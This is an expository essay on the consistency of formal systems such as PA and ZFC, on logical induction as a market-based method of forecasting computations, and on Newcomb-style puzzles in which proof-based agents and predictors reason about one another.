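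W. V. Quine published his *Mathematical Logic* in 1940, nearly forty years after Russell's letter, with rules designed to avoid the known paradoxes. In 1942 Rosser derived one of them, the Burali-Forti paradox, from those rules. The paradox concerns the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. If all the ordinals formed a set, that set would have an ordinal of its own, larger than every ordinal and so larger than itself. Quine's rules allowed slightly too many collections to count as sets. Hao Wang found a way to tighten the rules, and Quine adopted it in the 1951 edition.

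Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory sorted mathematical objects into types. One of these was the type of all types, which therefore contained itself. Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that this leads to a contradiction, again related to Burali-Forti's. Martin-Löf replaced the single type with a hierarchy in which each level contains only the types below it. He had argued in his original paper that every computation in the system ends, which would make the system consistent. But his argument relied on assumptions of the same kind as the type of all types, so it didn't rule out a contradiction.

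Reinhardt cardinals came from the study of very large infinite sets. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed as an axiom that some map from the universe of sets into itself preserves the truth of every statement about sets but moves at least one set. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that no such map exists if the axiom of choice holds. Nobody has derived a contradiction from Reinhardt's axiom without the axiom of choice. Yet Kurt Gödel had proved in 1938 that adding the axiom of choice to the other axioms of ZFC cannot introduce a contradiction if those axioms are consistent. Whether an axiom is safe to add therefore depends on which axioms the system already has.

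In each of these four cases, a person found the contradiction through an idea rather than by listing proofs, and Rosser and Girard both adapted a known paradox. We also cannot infer from these cases how often strong systems are inconsistent, because we know only of contradictions that were short enough for somebody to find.

### Why logicians trust PA and ZFC

People usually trust PA because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, and true statements cannot contradict each other. This reason supports PA's soundness as well as its consistency. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that the whole numbers form a definite collection about which every statement is either true or false.

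In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a consistency proof for PA that assumes less. He assigned an ordinal to every proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist. The argument needs only a weak form of arithmetic plus induction along the ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal.

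Gentzen's assumptions are neither stronger nor weaker than PA, because neither system proves everything the other does. Gentzen's assumptions prove Con(PA), which PA does not, but they do not prove ordinary induction for every property that PA covers. Whether they are more certain than PA is a matter of opinion. Stephen Kleene left the question to individual judgement in 1952, and Alfred Tarski said that the proof had made the consistency of arithmetic at most very slightly more evident to him.

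PA can also prove the consistency of any finite number of its own axioms. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (Hamkins, 2018) uses this theorem, which is due to Andrzej Mostowski. These proofs give no independent reason to trust PA, even though any contradiction would involve only finitely many axioms, because an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including these.

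The grounds for believing that ZFC is consistent are weaker. Its axioms fit a picture in which sets are formed in stages, and each set contains only sets from earlier stages. No set can then contain itself, and Russell's set and the set of all ordinals never appear. Mathematicians, including specialists who looked for a contradiction, have also worked in ZFC or close relatives of it for about a century without finding one. But ZFC has no consistency proof comparable to Gentzen's. The existing proofs assume still larger infinite sets, which someone who doubts ZFC has no reason to accept.

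A few mathematicians have doubted PA itself. Parikh, thinking of numbers such as 67^(257^729), wrote in his 1971 paper that conventional mathematics contains "a large element of phantasy". Edward Nelson objected to induction, and in September 2011 he announced that PA was inconsistent. PA proves that Q is consistent, and Nelson believed he could show that PA also proves that Q is inconsistent. Within days Terence Tao found an error in the argument, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

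That episode is modest evidence that PA is consistent, since a capable mathematician spent years looking for a contradiction and did not find one, but it provides no lower bound on L. The bound in terms of L and t shows that if Nelson's suspicion were right, even a PA proof of ordinary length could give a wrong prediction about an agent with a long run.

### Is the risk easy to forget?

Demski warns that a stronger logic may introduce inconsistencies. This is the right concern for ordinary agents that finish computing, but it is too narrow for the agent with an oracle in Demski's own puzzle, because axioms that are consistent but unsound can also lead to a wrong forecast about that agent.

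He thinks people forget the risk because they assume that one can easily add axioms to a consistent system, which is false in general. Kunen's theorem is a counterexample from research, and S plus Con(S) is another, even though the added axiom is true. But research on proof-based agents mostly uses PA+1, PA+2 and the later systems in that sequence, all of which are sound if PA is. Someone who already trusts PA as a description of the whole numbers takes on almost no extra risk by using them, so leaving the risk unmentioned in these cases may not be an oversight.

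When logicians propose a new kind of axiom, they generally try to prove that the new system is consistent if an older one is, as Gödel did for the axiom of choice. When no such proof is available, as with axioms that say certain large infinite sets exist, they say so and look for contradictions.

The risk is much greater for a predictor that collects its own axioms. Suppose it has seen a thousand agents of some type one-box and adopts "every agent of this type one-boxes" as an axiom. A single exception makes the system inconsistent, and if that agent runs for 10^12 steps, the predictor may never find out.

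Demski compares this danger with the fallible early predictions of a logical inductor, but the errors can behave differently. An inductor that is wrong about one agent may still be right about the next, whereas a contradiction in the axioms casts doubt on every forecast that depends on them. A predictor that gives the generalisation a high probability, instead of making it an axiom, can remain consistent when it meets the exception and then lower the probability.

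## How can a predictor learn to forecast computations it cannot run?

A predictor that gives a generalisation a probability, instead of adopting it as an axiom, needs a rule for choosing and revising that probability. Ordinary probability theory has no such rule for logical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they haven't computed it.

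*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no betting strategy with limited computing time can win an unlimited amount from the predictor. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But nobody with limited computing power can avoid every such loss, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit of π can arrange a sure win against someone who has not.

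### A market in mathematical statements

Their method treats probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the predictor prices "this agent one-boxes" at 70 cents, it gives the statement a probability of 70% and must buy or sell shares at that price. Each day goes as follows:

1. A theorem prover extends its list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
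2. Each trader, which is a program, submits a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must work out the rule in time polynomial in n.
3. The predictor sets the day's prices and fills the orders that the rules produce at those prices.

A trader may hold shares in statements that nobody has proved or disproved, so its holdings can have more than one possible value. Each assignment of true or false to statements gives one such value, provided it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proven so far true. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

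Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has spent $50 on shares that are now worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. It never risked more than $50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover has listed "φ or ψ", every remaining assignment of truth values makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only on proof would price the chance that a statement is provable. Logical induction values shares across all the remaining assignments, so it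 can give an unprovable statement a probability above zero and make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

### How a trader's profits correct the prices

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be agents that all one-box, and suppose PA cannot prove this for the whole family at once. Agent Aₙ runs so long that the theorem prover does not find a proof that Aₙ one-boxes until day 2ⁿ. Writing down the statement "Aₙ one-boxes" is quick, because it requires only the agent's code.

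Now suppose that, for infinitely many n, the predictor prices "Aₙ one-boxes" below 90 cents on day n. A trader could then repeat these steps:

1. Wait for a day n on which "Aₙ one-boxes" costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until day 2ⁿ, when the proof appears and the share is certain to be worth $1.
3. Return to step 1.

Each round earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at stake. It can always find another round, so its gains have no limit and it exploits the market. A logical inductor can therefore price the nth statement below 90 cents on day n only finitely many times. The same argument works for any other price below $1, so the price on day n tends to $1 even though the proof is still 2ⁿ − n days away.

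Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result provability induction. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all theorems, and some program can write out φₙ in time polynomial in n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

If the statements are all disprovable, the price tends to 0. The theorem sets no limit on how long the programs in the statements run, so the delay before the proof could grow much faster than 2ⁿ. The theorem also applies to statements further along the list. A program can write out the n²th statement in polynomial time, so if the statements are all provable, the price of that statement on day n also tends to 1. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy verifying many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, then trusting new ones long before he could prove them.

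The trader above also shows that the theorem may provide little information about prices on any particular date. If the trader buys a share on day 10, it waits until day 1,024 for the proof. If it buys its next share on day 1,024, it waits until day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would exploit low prices faster, but the theorem does not specify how soon the prices become accurate.

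The amount of computing in a "day" also varies. The traders' time is polynomial in n, but the inductor may need far longer to set its prices. Its forecast of Aₙ is early only if Aₙ runs for longer than the inductor takes to reach day n. Some families of agents do run that long, because their running time can grow as fast as any computable function. Running agents that take only 2ⁿ steps might be quicker than computing the prices.

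### Finding prices that no trader can beat

A logical inductor must be unexploitable by infinitely many traders, but its prices on any one day depend on only finitely many of them. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in three stages.

The simplest case is a single trader whose orders change continuously with the price. Suppose it buys shares of φ below 60 cents, sells them above 60 cents, and orders less and less as the price approaches 60 cents. At 60 cents it does not trade, so it cannot gain anything. If a trader would buy at every price, the predictor charges $1, the most a share can be worth. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to a trader that deals in many statements at once. The predictor finds suitable prices by trying lists of fractions in turn. It accepts prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to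 be true. However many days pass, these gains total less than $1.

The second stage caps each trader's losses by scaling down any trade that could make it lose more than a fixed budget. The third combines all polynomial-time traders into one firm and weights the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). The other traders can reduce the firm's total by at most $2, so if any one trader could gain without limit, the firm could too. But the predictor sets prices that keep the firm's gains below $1, so no trader in it exploits the market.

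The construction requires the traders' rules to be continuous. A trader that switched abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above could leave the predictor with no price at which the trader stopped trading. The algorithm is extremely slow because, to test a list of prices, it considers every way of assigning true or false to the traded statements. For 100 statements, there are more than 10^30 ways.

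### Agents with no exact pattern

Some agents follow no pattern that a program can compute quickly. Suppose each agent in a family scrambles a number for a very long time, then two-boxes if the result ends in 00 and one-boxes otherwise. About 99% of them will one-box, but an early predictor may be unable to tell which ones will two-box.

The theorem for this case depends on what it means for a sequence to look random to a limited observer. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be statements that PA can each prove or disprove, and that a program can write out in polynomial time. Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is provable and 0 if it is not. A selection rule gives each statement a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The rule must run in polynomial time and may depend continuously on the prices so far. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if every such rule gives

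(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

In that case, Pₙ(φₙ) → p. If the scrambling agents have this property with p = 0.99, the inductor's price for "the nth agent one-boxes" tends to 99 cents. If the price stayed at 95 cents, a trader could spread small purchases over many agents and gain an average of 4 cents per share. If it stayed at $1, the trader could sell instead and gain an average of 1 cent per share. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with digits of π too far out for any efficient method to predict. The price of "this digit is a 7" then tends to 10 cents.

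The condition must hold for every selection rule, so an overall frequency of 99% is not enough. If all the exceptions had an even number in their code, a rule could select the even-numbered agents, and a smaller share of them would be one-boxers. The theorem would then not apply, and a trader could profit from the difference until the prices reflected it.

Another theorem shows that the prices become consistent with logical relations between statements. Each agent either one-boxes or two-boxes, so the sum of the two statements' prices on day n tends to $1, even while both statements are uncertain. If PA also proves that each agent one-boxes whenever a certain shorter program outputs 1, the price of the statement that the agent one-boxes is at least the price of the statement that the program outputs 1, minus an error that tends to 0.

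Good probabilities can still produce a poor record when agents' choices are linked. Suppose agents come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the agents in a group make the same choice, determined by whether some very late digit of π is even. A predictor that cannot compute the digit should give each agent a 50% chance of one-boxing. But if the group of 1,000 all one-box, at least 90% of the first 1,111 agents have one-boxed. If the next 10,000 all two-box, at least 90% of all agents so far have two-boxed. *Logical Induction* uses a similar example to show that the frequency of true statements can swing forever even when the probabilities are good. A version of the pseudorandomness theorem covers such groups by requiring selection rules to wait for outcomes before placing much more weight on further agents, and the probability still tends to 50%.

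Checking for bias in such cases requires feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor's average error tends to zero on forecasts spaced so that a program has time to compute each outcome before the next forecast. For late agents, this spacing is enormous. If the outcome for Aₙ takes until day 2ⁿ to compute, forecasts on days 10, 1,024 and 2^1024 are far enough apart, but those on days 10, 11 and 12 are not.

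### Can a young inductor forecast a much later agent?

In *Logical Time*, Demski claims that if an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, relatively young logical inductors can forecast it accurately, even when the agent has much more computing power than they do. Provability induction supports this. Suppose an agent U can run with different budgets and one-boxes with every budget from the thousandth onwards. The inductor's price for "U one-boxes with the nth budget" then tends to $1. The first 999 decisions do not matter, because replacing those statements with 1 + 1 = 2 would give a sequence of theorems. The nth budget can be any computable function of n, so the agent may have vastly more time than the inductor.

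The pattern doesn't have to be constant. If U one-boxes exactly when n is a square number, a program can quickly write out the right forecast for each n, so the theorem applies to those forecasts. If the pattern is too hard to compute, Demski's claim holds only in a weaker form, because the inductor may learn no more than how often the agent one-boxes.

His word "eventually" allows for serious mistakes along the way. Suppose U one-boxes with small budgets because it cannot work out what is in the opaque box, then two-boxes once its budget reaches a million steps. An inductor that has learned from the small budgets will still expect one-boxing at a million steps, and no theorem guarantees that this forecast is correct. If U two-boxes from then on, the prices will eventually adjust, but that doesn't help someone who needs only the forecast for a million steps.

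Demski adds that agents using logical inductors to make decisions can forecast each other from what similar agents do in similar situations. They learn from cases that are already settled, so they avoid an endless regress in which each must finish simulating the other. Proof-based agents such as FairBot can also avoid a regress, because Löb's theorem gives them a proof of cooperation.

### Does learning replace stronger axioms?

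Demski thinks that computing time and logical strength merge for logical inductors because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict.

The evidence comes from theorems about consistency. Recall that Con(T, m) states that no proof in T of up to m symbols ends in a contradiction. For any consistent formal system T and any computable function f,

Pₙ(Con(T, f(n))) → 1.

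This follows from provability induction, because checking every string of up to f(n) symbols proves each statement. T can be PA, the source of the inductor's theorems, or a stronger system such as ZFC. So if ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction of up to f(n) symbols, however fast f grows.

This helps predict agents whose decisions depend on a search finding nothing. Suppose agent Sₙ searches every PA proof of up to 10ⁿ symbols for a contradiction and one-boxes if it finds none. With Con(PA) as an extra axiom, there is a short proof that every Sₙ one-boxes, but the price an inductor over PA assigns to Sₙ one-boxing tends to $1 even without that axiom.

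The same holds for any family of ordinary agents that finish, as long as a program can write out the forecasts quickly. If a stronger consistent system proves what each agent will do, those forecasts are true, and PA can also prove each one by following the agent's run. By provability induction, the price then approaches $1, so Demski is right about these agents in the limit.

Stronger axioms still have an advantage when predicting a single agent. A predictor that assumes Con(PA) can forecast S₁₀₀ without data on other agents. An inductor may first need data from many smaller searches, and nobody knows whether its forecast will be accurate by day 100.

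The two also differ on Con(PA) itself. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor disproves Con(PA), and the price of such a statement tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot tend to 0, because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader would spend 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, buying at least one share each time. It would collect more and more shares while spending less than $1 in total. PA never disproves Con(PA), so there would always be an assignment in which every share is worth $1, and the trader's highest possible value would have no limit. By the same argument for the negation of Con(PA), the price cannot tend to $1 either.

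So an inductor over PA can become nearly certain that each particular search will fail without becoming certain that all of them will. The same can happen with agents. If every agent in a family one-boxes but PA cannot prove that they all do, the price for each new agent tends to $1, while the price of "every agent in this family one-boxes" stays below some number less than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have logically consistent probabilities in the limit and also become certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it, a condition the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964.

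More computing time therefore does not replace stronger axioms when the agent being predicted has an oracle. For example, the earlier agent asks whether PA has a contradiction of any length and one-boxes only if the answer is yes. PA plus Con(PA) proves that it two-boxes, but an inductor over PA will always assign some probability to one-boxing. Demski's original puzzle involved an agent with such an oracle, so computing time and strength of axioms do not fully merge in the case that led him to distinguish them.

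Conditioning can bring in the stronger axiom. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 100%. Conditioning every price of an inductor over PA on Con(PA) gives a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA). The early conditional probabilities may be nonsense. If the inductor has not yet learned how "φ and ψ" is related to ψ, it might price the first at 12 cents and the second at only 1 cent, a ratio of 1,200% before the cap.

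### Learning that a system is inconsistent

A program that called every system consistent until somebody found a contradiction would also pass the tests on Con(T, f(n)). Garrabrant and colleagues concede that those results are unimpressive on their own, and add one that such a program would fail. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are all inconsistent, and a program can write out a description of Tₙ in polynomial time, then

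Pₙ("Tₙ is inconsistent") → 1.

For example, suppose every Aₙ one-boxes, and let Tₙ be PA plus the false axiom "Aₙ two-boxes". Tₙ is inconsistent, but deriving the contradiction may require following Aₙ's entire run. The inductor still learns to assign low probability to Tₙ's consistency by day n, long before anyone could write out the contradiction.

This gives some protection against the hidden contradictions that can mislead a predictor with a short proof limit, but only if the predictor has seen a series of similar mistakes. A predictor that adopts one false axiom about one unusual agent may have nothing to learn from, and the theorem does not establish how long it will keep assigning a high probability to the system's consistency. The results also assume that the inductor's own theorem prover uses consistent axioms. If PA were inconsistent, an inductor over PA would have none of these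 guarantees.

### How long does learning take?

Logical inductors have no general deadline for getting their prices right. An inductor would still meet the definition if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because the definition rules out only unlimited gains from trading. But anyone who relied on that day's forecasts would be badly misled.

No computable rule can supply a deadline for all statements. Suppose a program could take any theorem φ and any margin, such as 1%, and name a day after which the price of φ always stays within that margin of $1. One could then determine whether any given statement is provable by running two searches side by side:

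1. Look for a proof of the statement.
2. Look for a margin and a day past the program's deadline on which the price is still too low.

If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not provable, its price tends to some value below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. Together the searches would decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do for a system like PA, so the assumed program cannot exist. This argument needs a deadline for every theorem, so it leaves open whether someone could find a useful deadline for a narrower class, such as agents whose running times are known.

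If a family follows an exact pattern that a program can compute quickly, the inductor eventually stops making large errors, but nobody can say when. If the family is pseudorandom with a frequency of 99%, the inductor keeps making errors forever, about one in every hundred predictions.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges, and does not choose which questions to spend time on. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days it needs to become accurate, but leave the size of that trade-off as an open question. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged account, adds that how the algorithm updates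 its probabilities is not very transparent. The theorems show that this kind of learning is possible in principle, but they give no reason to trust any particular forecast from a real program.

### What running the agent still adds

Demski inferred that a late agent always adds a small amount of information to an early forecast. Information theory can measure how much. An outcome to which a forecast gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If a predictor gives one-boxing a 99% chance, seeing the agent one-box adds about 0.0145 bits and seeing it two-box adds about 6.6 bits. If the forecast is calibrated, meaning that 99% of such agents do one-box, the average is

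0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

| Calibrated forecast | Bits gained if it is right | Bits gained if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 10.0 | 0.011 |

Suppose somebody runs 1,000 agents and wants to send the results to a person who already has a calibrated 99% forecast that each agent will one-box. If the agents' choices are independent, an efficient code needs about 81 bits on average, compared with 1,000 bits if the recipient had no idea what any agent would do. Most of the 81 bits identify the ten or so agents that two-boxed.

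The average is higher if the forecasts are too confident. If only 95% of the agents one-box, a forecast of 99% leaves an average of about 0.35 bits to learn from each run, compared with 0.29 for a calibrated forecast of 95%.

Demski's claim that running a computation always adds information is too strong. A short proof already shows what the program that counts to 10^100 will output, so running it adds nothing. For agents that follow a learnable pattern, the price tends to $1 and the information from each new run tends to zero. Each run continues to add about the same amount of information on average only for agents that remain partly unpredictable, such as the scrambling agents.

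### Other standards for a limited forecaster

Logical induction judges a forecaster by how much money others can make by betting against it. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) instead uses the average squared difference between an estimator's answers and the true ones, on problems drawn at random. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator can lower this error by more than an amount that becomes negligible as the problems get larger.

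Suppose 99% of randomly drawn agents one-box, and no fast program can detect a pattern in which ones do. Estimating a 0.99 probability of one-boxing for each agent gives a mean squared error of 0.0099. Estimating 1 gives 0.01, and estimating 0.9 gives 0.018. An optimal estimator would therefore estimate close to 0.99, and a logical inductor's price also tends to that value.

An optimal estimator is a natural goal when the population of agents is known, because it limits the average error over that population. A logical inductor needs no assumption about where the statements come from, but its guarantees apply to long sequences of statements. Neither limits the error on one particular agent.

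A predictor may also care more about choosing well than about assigning a probability to every statement. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer study an agent that faces a series of decisions whose consequences it cannot fully work out. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend an option and estimate its reward. Roughly, the agent must keep testing each hypothesis and follow those whose estimates of high reward prove correct.

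Such an agent learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payout. It would therefore come to value a bet that pays $1 if a scrambling agent one-boxes at about 99 cents, the same as the market price. But an agent that learns this way sees only the rewards of the options it takes, whereas the theorem prover in logical induction eventually proves every provable statement, whether or not anyone bet on it. The learning agent therefore has to keep trying options that look worse, in case its estimates for them are wrong.

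### What price does a contrary agent get?

An agent that runs for long enough can compute the inductor's price and act against it. Suppose agent Cₙ computes the price of a share in "Cₙ one-boxes" on day n, then one-boxes if the price is below 50 cents and two-boxes otherwise. No price can be close to the share's value, because at 10 cents the agent one-boxes and the share is worth $1, while at 90 cents it two-boxes and the share is worth nothing.

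The inductor's price tends to 50 cents. If it stayed near 40 cents, traders could profit by buying shares certain to pay $1, and if it stayed near 60 cents, they could profit by selling shares certain to pay nothing. The traders' orders change continuously with the price, so their buying and selling balance somewhere between these prices. When the price is very close to 50 cents, a trader cannot react sharply enough to profit from which side of the threshold it is on.

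*Logical Induction* proves that, for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, if φₙ is true exactly when its price Pₙ(φₙ) is less than p, then that price tends to p. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents. The proportion of true statements so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, but it need not converge to 80%.

So the probabilities can remain unbiased even when every yes-or-no forecast is wrong. Suppose the predictor has to turn its price for Cₙ into a definite forecast, and forecasts one-boxing whenever the price is 50 cents or more. By diagonalisation, Cₙ then does the opposite of the forecast every time, but a price near 50 cents is at least a sign that the forecast is unreliable.

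The difficulty affects only the price that the agent consults. Cₙ acts on the price from day n and does not respond to later prices. Once the day-n price is fixed, anyone with enough computing power can check which side of 50 cents it fell on, so the inductor's price for "Cₙ one-boxes" eventually moves to $1 or to zero.

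## What goes wrong when the agent can work out the prediction?

An agent that can compute its predictor's forecast may simply want as much money as possible and treat the forecast as another fact about its situation, with no wish to defy it. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, who writes on decision theory, described a version of Newcomb's problem in which this attitude costs the agent nearly a million dollars. The problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor". Drescher distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples by Wei Dai and others, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

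The agent follows updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed. The agent considers what would follow if its own program gave one output or another, then gives the output with the best result. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this agent one-boxes, because a reliable predictor fills the box for programs that output "one-box".

Drescher's predictor reasons in general terms from what it knows of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without running the agent. But the agent can run the predictor in full.

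1. The agent runs the predictor and becomes certain of what the opaque box holds.
2. It remains equally certain whichever action it considers. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent two-boxes.
3. The predictor cannot follow the agent's computation in detail, but it can foresee that the agent will reason in this way. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
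4. The agent's simulation therefore shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

The early predictor's forecast is right, so no accuracy is lost. The agent's computing power leaves it worse off, since it would have got $1,000,000 if it had been unable to run the predictor and the predictor had recognised it as a one-boxer. Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, under which the predictor could tell that the agent would one-box.

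The argument also applies to agents that don't use updateless decision theory. A reader of Slepnev's post applied it to AIXI, an idealised learning agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI can work out whether the box is full, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor can easily anticipate this.

### Slepnev's model

Drescher's account leaves open how the predictor foresees the agent's reasoning. In Slepnev's version, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent searches all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor searches all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, and fills the boxes according to any prediction it proves. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent.

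If the agent works out the forecast by writing out the predictor's search, M must be far larger than N. With an alphabet of 100 characters and N = 1,000, that search covers about 10^2000 strings, so the agent's proof would need at least that many symbols. The predictor's proof can be short because it can refer to M by a short name.

Let X be the amount that the predictor puts in the opaque box. The predictor can reason about the agent as follows:

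1. The agent has room to trace the predictor's run, so it will find a proof of the value of X.
2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing yields X dollars and that two-boxing yields X + 1,000.
3. It would one-box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing yields more than X + 1,000.
4. If it then did one-box, its formal system would prove two different payoffs for the same action, and so would be inconsistent. The predictor's extra axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

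This argument works for any X. The predictor can use it before deciding what to put in the box and without knowing its own forecast.

### When the agent trusts the predictor

LaVictoire's 2015 post on agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor compares a version of Slepnev's model with a case that turns out well. In both, one party uses ZFC and the other PA. ZFC proves that PA is sound, but PA does not even prove that ZFC is consistent.

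In the case that turns out well, the predictor goes through all PA proofs until it finds one that settles whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. It fills the box if it has proved one-boxing and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent searches only ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. It first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, and takes that action if it finds one. If it finds none, it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If every search fails, it two-boxes.

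LaVictoire shows that this agent one-boxes if N is large enough and ZFC is consistent:

1. The agent reads a limited number of proofs, so it is certain to stop. By LaVictoire's lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. ZFC therefore has short proofs that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
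3. The search for $1,001,000 finds nothing. If it found a proof that some action yields this sum, the agent would take that action and get less. ZFC could prove the true payoff by following the run, so it would be inconsistent.
4. The search for $1,000,000 finds the short proof that one-boxing yields this sum. By the reasoning in step 3, no proof within the limit shows that two-boxing yields it. The agent one-boxes.
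5. PA can prove this choice by copying out the agent's run. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent works out the prediction by relying on a general fact about PA, that PA's proofs about the agent are correct and complete. This is why LaVictoire calls the case "agent trusts predictor". The agent doesn't run the predictor, which searches PA proofs far too long for the agent to write out.

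### When the agent simulates the predictor

Now LaVictoire exchanges the two systems. The predictor reads ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and leaves the box empty if it finds no proof either way. The agent runs its four searches over all PA proofs, however long. It moves on from one sum to the next only when no proof of any length exists, so it needs an oracle like the one in Demski's puzzle about logical time. (The predictor in the other case needs no oracle, because PA is certain to have a proof of what the agent does.)

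The predictor can prove that this agent two-boxes, without first knowing what it will itself forecast:

1. The predictor is certain to stop, so PA can prove what its forecast is by copying out its run. ZFC has a short proof of this general fact.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It has no proof that one-boxing yields this sum, because the agent would act on it and get only $1,000,000. The agent takes both boxes.
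3. Suppose the box is empty. PA then proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. Any proof of a larger sum, or of $1,000 for one-boxing, would lead the agent to take that action and get less than the proven sum. PA would have proved a falsehood, which ZFC rules out by proving that PA is sound. The agent again takes both boxes.
4. These steps all have short proofs in ZFC. The predictor finds a proof of two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

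| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proofs | ZFC, up to N symbols | PA, any length |
| Predictor's proofs | PA, any length | ZFC, up to N symbols |
| Forecast | One-boxing, correct | Two-boxing, correct |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent with an oracle gets $1,000, while a program that outputs "one-box" without any computation would get $1,000,000 from either predictor, since its choice can be proved in a few lines.

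### The missing link

The agent that trusts its predictor one-boxes because it can prove that the box is full if it one-boxes. The proof relies on the predictor's unlimited search. If the agent one-boxes, there is a proof of this in PA, and the predictor will eventually find it.

This step fails when the systems are swapped. The predictor now reads only N symbols, and the agent's decision may have no proof that short. PA therefore cannot infer from "the agent one-boxes" that "the predictor finds a proof that it does".

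PA can still prove what the predictor forecasts by copying out the predictor's search, which ends when the predictor finds a ZFC proof that the agent two-boxes. Someone who trusts ZFC would conclude that the agent does two-box, and that the box is empty for that reason. But PA, if it is sound, cannot prove that the agent two-boxes, even though the predictor proves it in ZFC within N symbols. If PA could prove it, PA could also prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, because anything follows from the false assumption that the agent one-boxes. The agent would find that proof in its first search and one-box, so PA would have proved something false.

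So PA can prove that the box is empty but can't rule out either action. PA therefore proves that one-boxing yields nothing, and the agent acts on that result.

### Oracles on both sides

LaVictoire also wrote up a version with no length limits, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. One party has ZFC and an oracle that determines whether ZFC proves a given statement. The other has PA+Π₁, which is PA plus every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for any given number. Con(PA) is one such statement.

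No program can list all the true statements of this form, so PA+Π₁ is not a formal system in the usual sense. In effect, its proofs can use an oracle that determines whether programs stop. The party that uses PA+Π₁ has a more powerful, second-level oracle, which determines what PA+Π₁ proves.

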